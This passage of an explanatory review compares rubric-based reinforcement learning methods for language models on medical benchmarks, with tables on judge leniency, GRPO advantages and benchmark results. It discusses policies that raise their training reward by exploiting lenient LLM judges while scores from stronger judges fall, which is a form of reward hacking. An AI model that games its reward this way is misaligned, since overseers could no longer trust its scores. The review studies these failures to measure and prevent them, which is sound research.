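2. GPT-5.5 removed everything that satisfied the criterion from each response but kept the general statements.
3. As a control, it made a second version that kept the required content and removed general statements instead.
4. The training judges scored all the versions again.

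| Judge | Still passes without the required content | Still passes without general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the required content therefore made a response lose its credit in only 18% to 30% of cases. The result depends on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 removed that content, because anything it left behind could justify a pass.

In another experiment, Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these judges. The training reward rose in both runs, but scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three judges agreed, which lowers the scores but doesn't explain why they fell during training.

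A single wrong verdict can reverse an update, as Prompt A shows. Suppose rollout 4, which doesn't state the interaction correctly, remarks that supplements can affect medicines, and the judge accepts this as a correct statement of the interaction. The reward for rollout 4 rises from 0.2 to 0.7:

| Rollout | Advantage with correct verdicts | Advantage with the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct, technical, doesn't ask) | −0.17 | −0.86 |
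| 2 (wrong, plain, asks) | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| 3 (meets everything) | 1.57 | 1.59 |
| 4 (wrong, plain, doesn't ask) | −1.22 | 0.12 |

Training now encourages rollout 4 and discourages the correct rollout 1 much more strongly, although the verdicts on rollout 1 are unchanged. Fan and Yoon point out that such reversals can happen but don't report how often.

### How MetaRubric checks for evidence

In MetaRubric, the judge gives each criterion three scores between 0 and 1. The first is for whether the response satisfies the criterion, the second for whether it contains the required content, and the third for whether the response and the permitted sources support that judgment. The lowest of the three replaces the usual verdict:

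$$\rho_k=\min(u_k^{\text{sat}},u_k^{\text{cov}},u_k^{\text{sup}})$$

A response that omits the required content should therefore score 0 even if the judge otherwise rates it highly. But the same judge gives all three scores in one reply, so it could miss the omission in all three. Repeating the deletion test with these scores would show how much they help, but Fan and Yoon don't report such a test.

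A response's rubric reward can't exceed a score for how well the evidence supports its claims overall, and the response loses up to half its reward if it is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. For most tasks, a small separate model also tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the response, and that model's success adds to the reward with a weight of 0.3.

MetaRubric also pairs each prompt with a version that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age. The trainer puts eight responses to each of the two prompts into a single GRPO group and scores each response on its own prompt's rubric. Unlike in ordinary GRPO, the responses in a group then have different criteria, so a good response to the harder prompt can get a negative advantage just because the other prompt is easier.

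Between training stages, the method changes the rubric. It raises the weights of groups of criteria that the policy often fails and lowers others, in each case by at most a factor of 1.2. A language model also rewrites ambiguous criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location". The trainer accepts a rewrite only if it makes verdicts on held-out responses agree better with reference verdicts and a separate review finds that the requirement is unchanged. In the published HealthBench settings, however, GPT-5.4-mini judges responses during training, proposes and reviews the rewrites, and supplies the reference verdicts. A rewrite could therefore pass because it makes the judge more consistent with itself.

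These are the results on PubMedQA, which asks biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe, and on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

| Model | PubMedQA, GRPO | PubMedQA, Dr. GRPO | PubMedQA, MetaRubric | HealthBench, GRPO | HealthBench, Dr. GRPO | HealthBench, MetaRubric |
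|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

On PubMedQA, MetaRubric beats GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points but Dr. GRPO by only 0.4 to 1.8 points, so changing the optimiser alone would give much of the reported gain. The small lead over Dr. GRPO is also uncertain, because each result comes from one training run and the test has only 500 questions, which gives an accuracy of 77% a standard error of about 1.9 points. MetaRubric uses ordinary GRPO, so combining it with Dr. GRPO might work better than either alone.

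The ablations suggest that checking for evidence was not the main source of improvement. For Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, removing the checks lowered the score by 1.22 points, while keeping the original criteria and weights throughout lowered it by 3.17, to slightly below ordinary GRPO. Retraining a model on the final rubric gave only 9.04. Fan and Yoon take this as a sign that the rubric has to change along with the policy. However, each variant was run only once, so chance could explain some of the differences.

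The published settings allow at most one proposed rewrite after each stage, but 4,727 of 10,448 HealthBench criteria changed at least once. Three epochs of training could not include that many stages, so the limit may apply to each prompt, or the experiment may have used different settings.

### What each measure rewards

The mean rubric score gives partial credit, while strict completion gives none. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions, as three invented models show on Prompts A and B:

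| Model | Prompt A (supplement) | Prompt B (letter) | Mean score | Strict completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | meets everything (1.0) | meets neither criterion (0) | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | correct and asks, but technical (0.8) | names a date, but too long (0.5) | 0.65 | 0% |
| 3 | wrong, but plain and asks (0.5) | meets both criteria (1.0) | 0.75 | 50% |

Model 2's mean score is 0.15 higher than model 1's, but its strict completion drops to zero. Model 3 has the highest mean score and ties for the highest strict completion, even though it gives wrong drug advice. Under strict completion, that mistake counts the same as any other failed criterion.

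In experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, training Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum raised its mean HealthBench score by 1.6 points but lowered strict completion from 4.2% to 3.8%. That drop amounts to two responses per run, so it could be due to chance.

Criteria from outside the training rubrics can reveal problems that both measures miss. HealthBench's physician-consensus criteria showed that medical answers became less appropriate after training on a weighted sum. But a language model still judges whether answers meet these criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared the verdicts of its test judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with those of physicians. On a measure that weights passes and fails equally, the judge scored 0.62 and the average physician 0.65. On complex responses, the judge scored 0.45 and physicians 0.57.

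Removing the rubric from the test doesn't solve the problem either. The same researchers asked two judges to compare responses from the untrained model and the model trained on the weighted sum, without giving them any criteria. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%, so the judges disagreed about which model was better.

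Benchmarks with known answers can be scored without a judge. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.6% after training on the weighted sum but was almost unchanged, at 65.1%, after training with ProRubric. Such questions test knowledge, so they are weak evidence of whether a model asks for missing details or explains its advice clearly.

Small benchmarks are also unreliable for comparing methods. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, ProRubric trailed the weighted sum by 3.5 and 5.6 points with two seeds and led it by 6.6 points with a third. Its average lead across seven benchmarks was steadier, at 1.3 points with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.4. Gains tend to be smaller on tests that don't resemble the training reward. On image questions with Qwen3-VL-4B, POW3R led the weighted sum by 1.7 points on the rubric score but by only 0.7 points on average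 across six outside benchmarks.

### Comparisons that are missing

The following table shows how five trials differ:

| Method | Training prompts | Judges | Main baselines | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | HealthBench | Qwen3-32B for training and testing | weighted sum | mean rubric score |
| POW3R | HealthBench; image questions | GPT-5.4-nano for training, GPT-5.4-mini for testing | weighted sum, class-balanced reward, all-or-nothing reward | mean rubric score, strict completion, outside benchmarks |
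| ProRubric | RubricHub; science questions | Doubao-mini for training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro for testing | weighted sum, one overall rating, RuscaRL | rubric coverage, physicians' criteria, outside benchmarks |
| CriPO | medical and science questions | GPT-4o-mini for one test, the training judge for another | weighted sum, RuscaRL, HeRL | average over rubric-scored benchmarks |
| MetaRubric | HealthBench; PubMedQA; dental X-rays | GPT-5.4-mini for training, GPT-5.5 for testing | GRPO and three variants, all with fixed rubrics | HealthBench accuracy criteria, PubMedQA accuracy, scores on dental images |

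All five trials include some form of weighted sum, and two include RuscaRL. None compares its method with any of the other four, and their scores can't be compared directly because the judges, prompts and base models differ.

The most useful missing comparison for alternation is with the class-balanced reward. MetaRubric and ProRubric both try to stop a model from earning credit for superficial mentions, but no trial in the table shows which does so better. It is also unclear whether alternation, POW3R or CriPO makes medical answers less appropriate, because their main measures reward meeting more criteria. Researchers could test this with the physician-consensus criteria, but for models trained on HealthBench, they would first have to remove those criteria from the training rubrics.

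### A checklist for a fair trial

A trial that compares these methods should run each one with several seeds and meet six conditions:

1. **One training judge.** Every method uses the same judge with the same instructions. Otherwise a better judge could look like a better method.
2. **One rubric set.** Every method starts with the same prompts, criteria and weights. If a method rewrites or adds criteria, a further run should train on the final rubric with an ordinary weighted sum.
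3. **Equal judge calls.** Over five epochs, alternation checks each criterion once, while the weighted sum checks it five times. Comparing methods after the same number of updates therefore gives them unequal amounts of judging. The trial should also compare them at an equal number of calls and count any calls used to choose classes or rewrite criteria.
4. **A separate test judge.** It should come from a different model family than the training judge, and researchers should check a sample of its verdicts against human experts. The untrained model needs a score from both judges, so that leniency can be told apart from exploitation.
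5. **A static class-balanced baseline.** A method that adapts its weights or trains in stages has to beat this baseline to show that the adaptation or the staging helps.
6. **Results by number of criteria.** Several methods behave differently on long and short rubrics, so an overall average could hide a method that helps on prompts with five criteria and fails on those with thirty.
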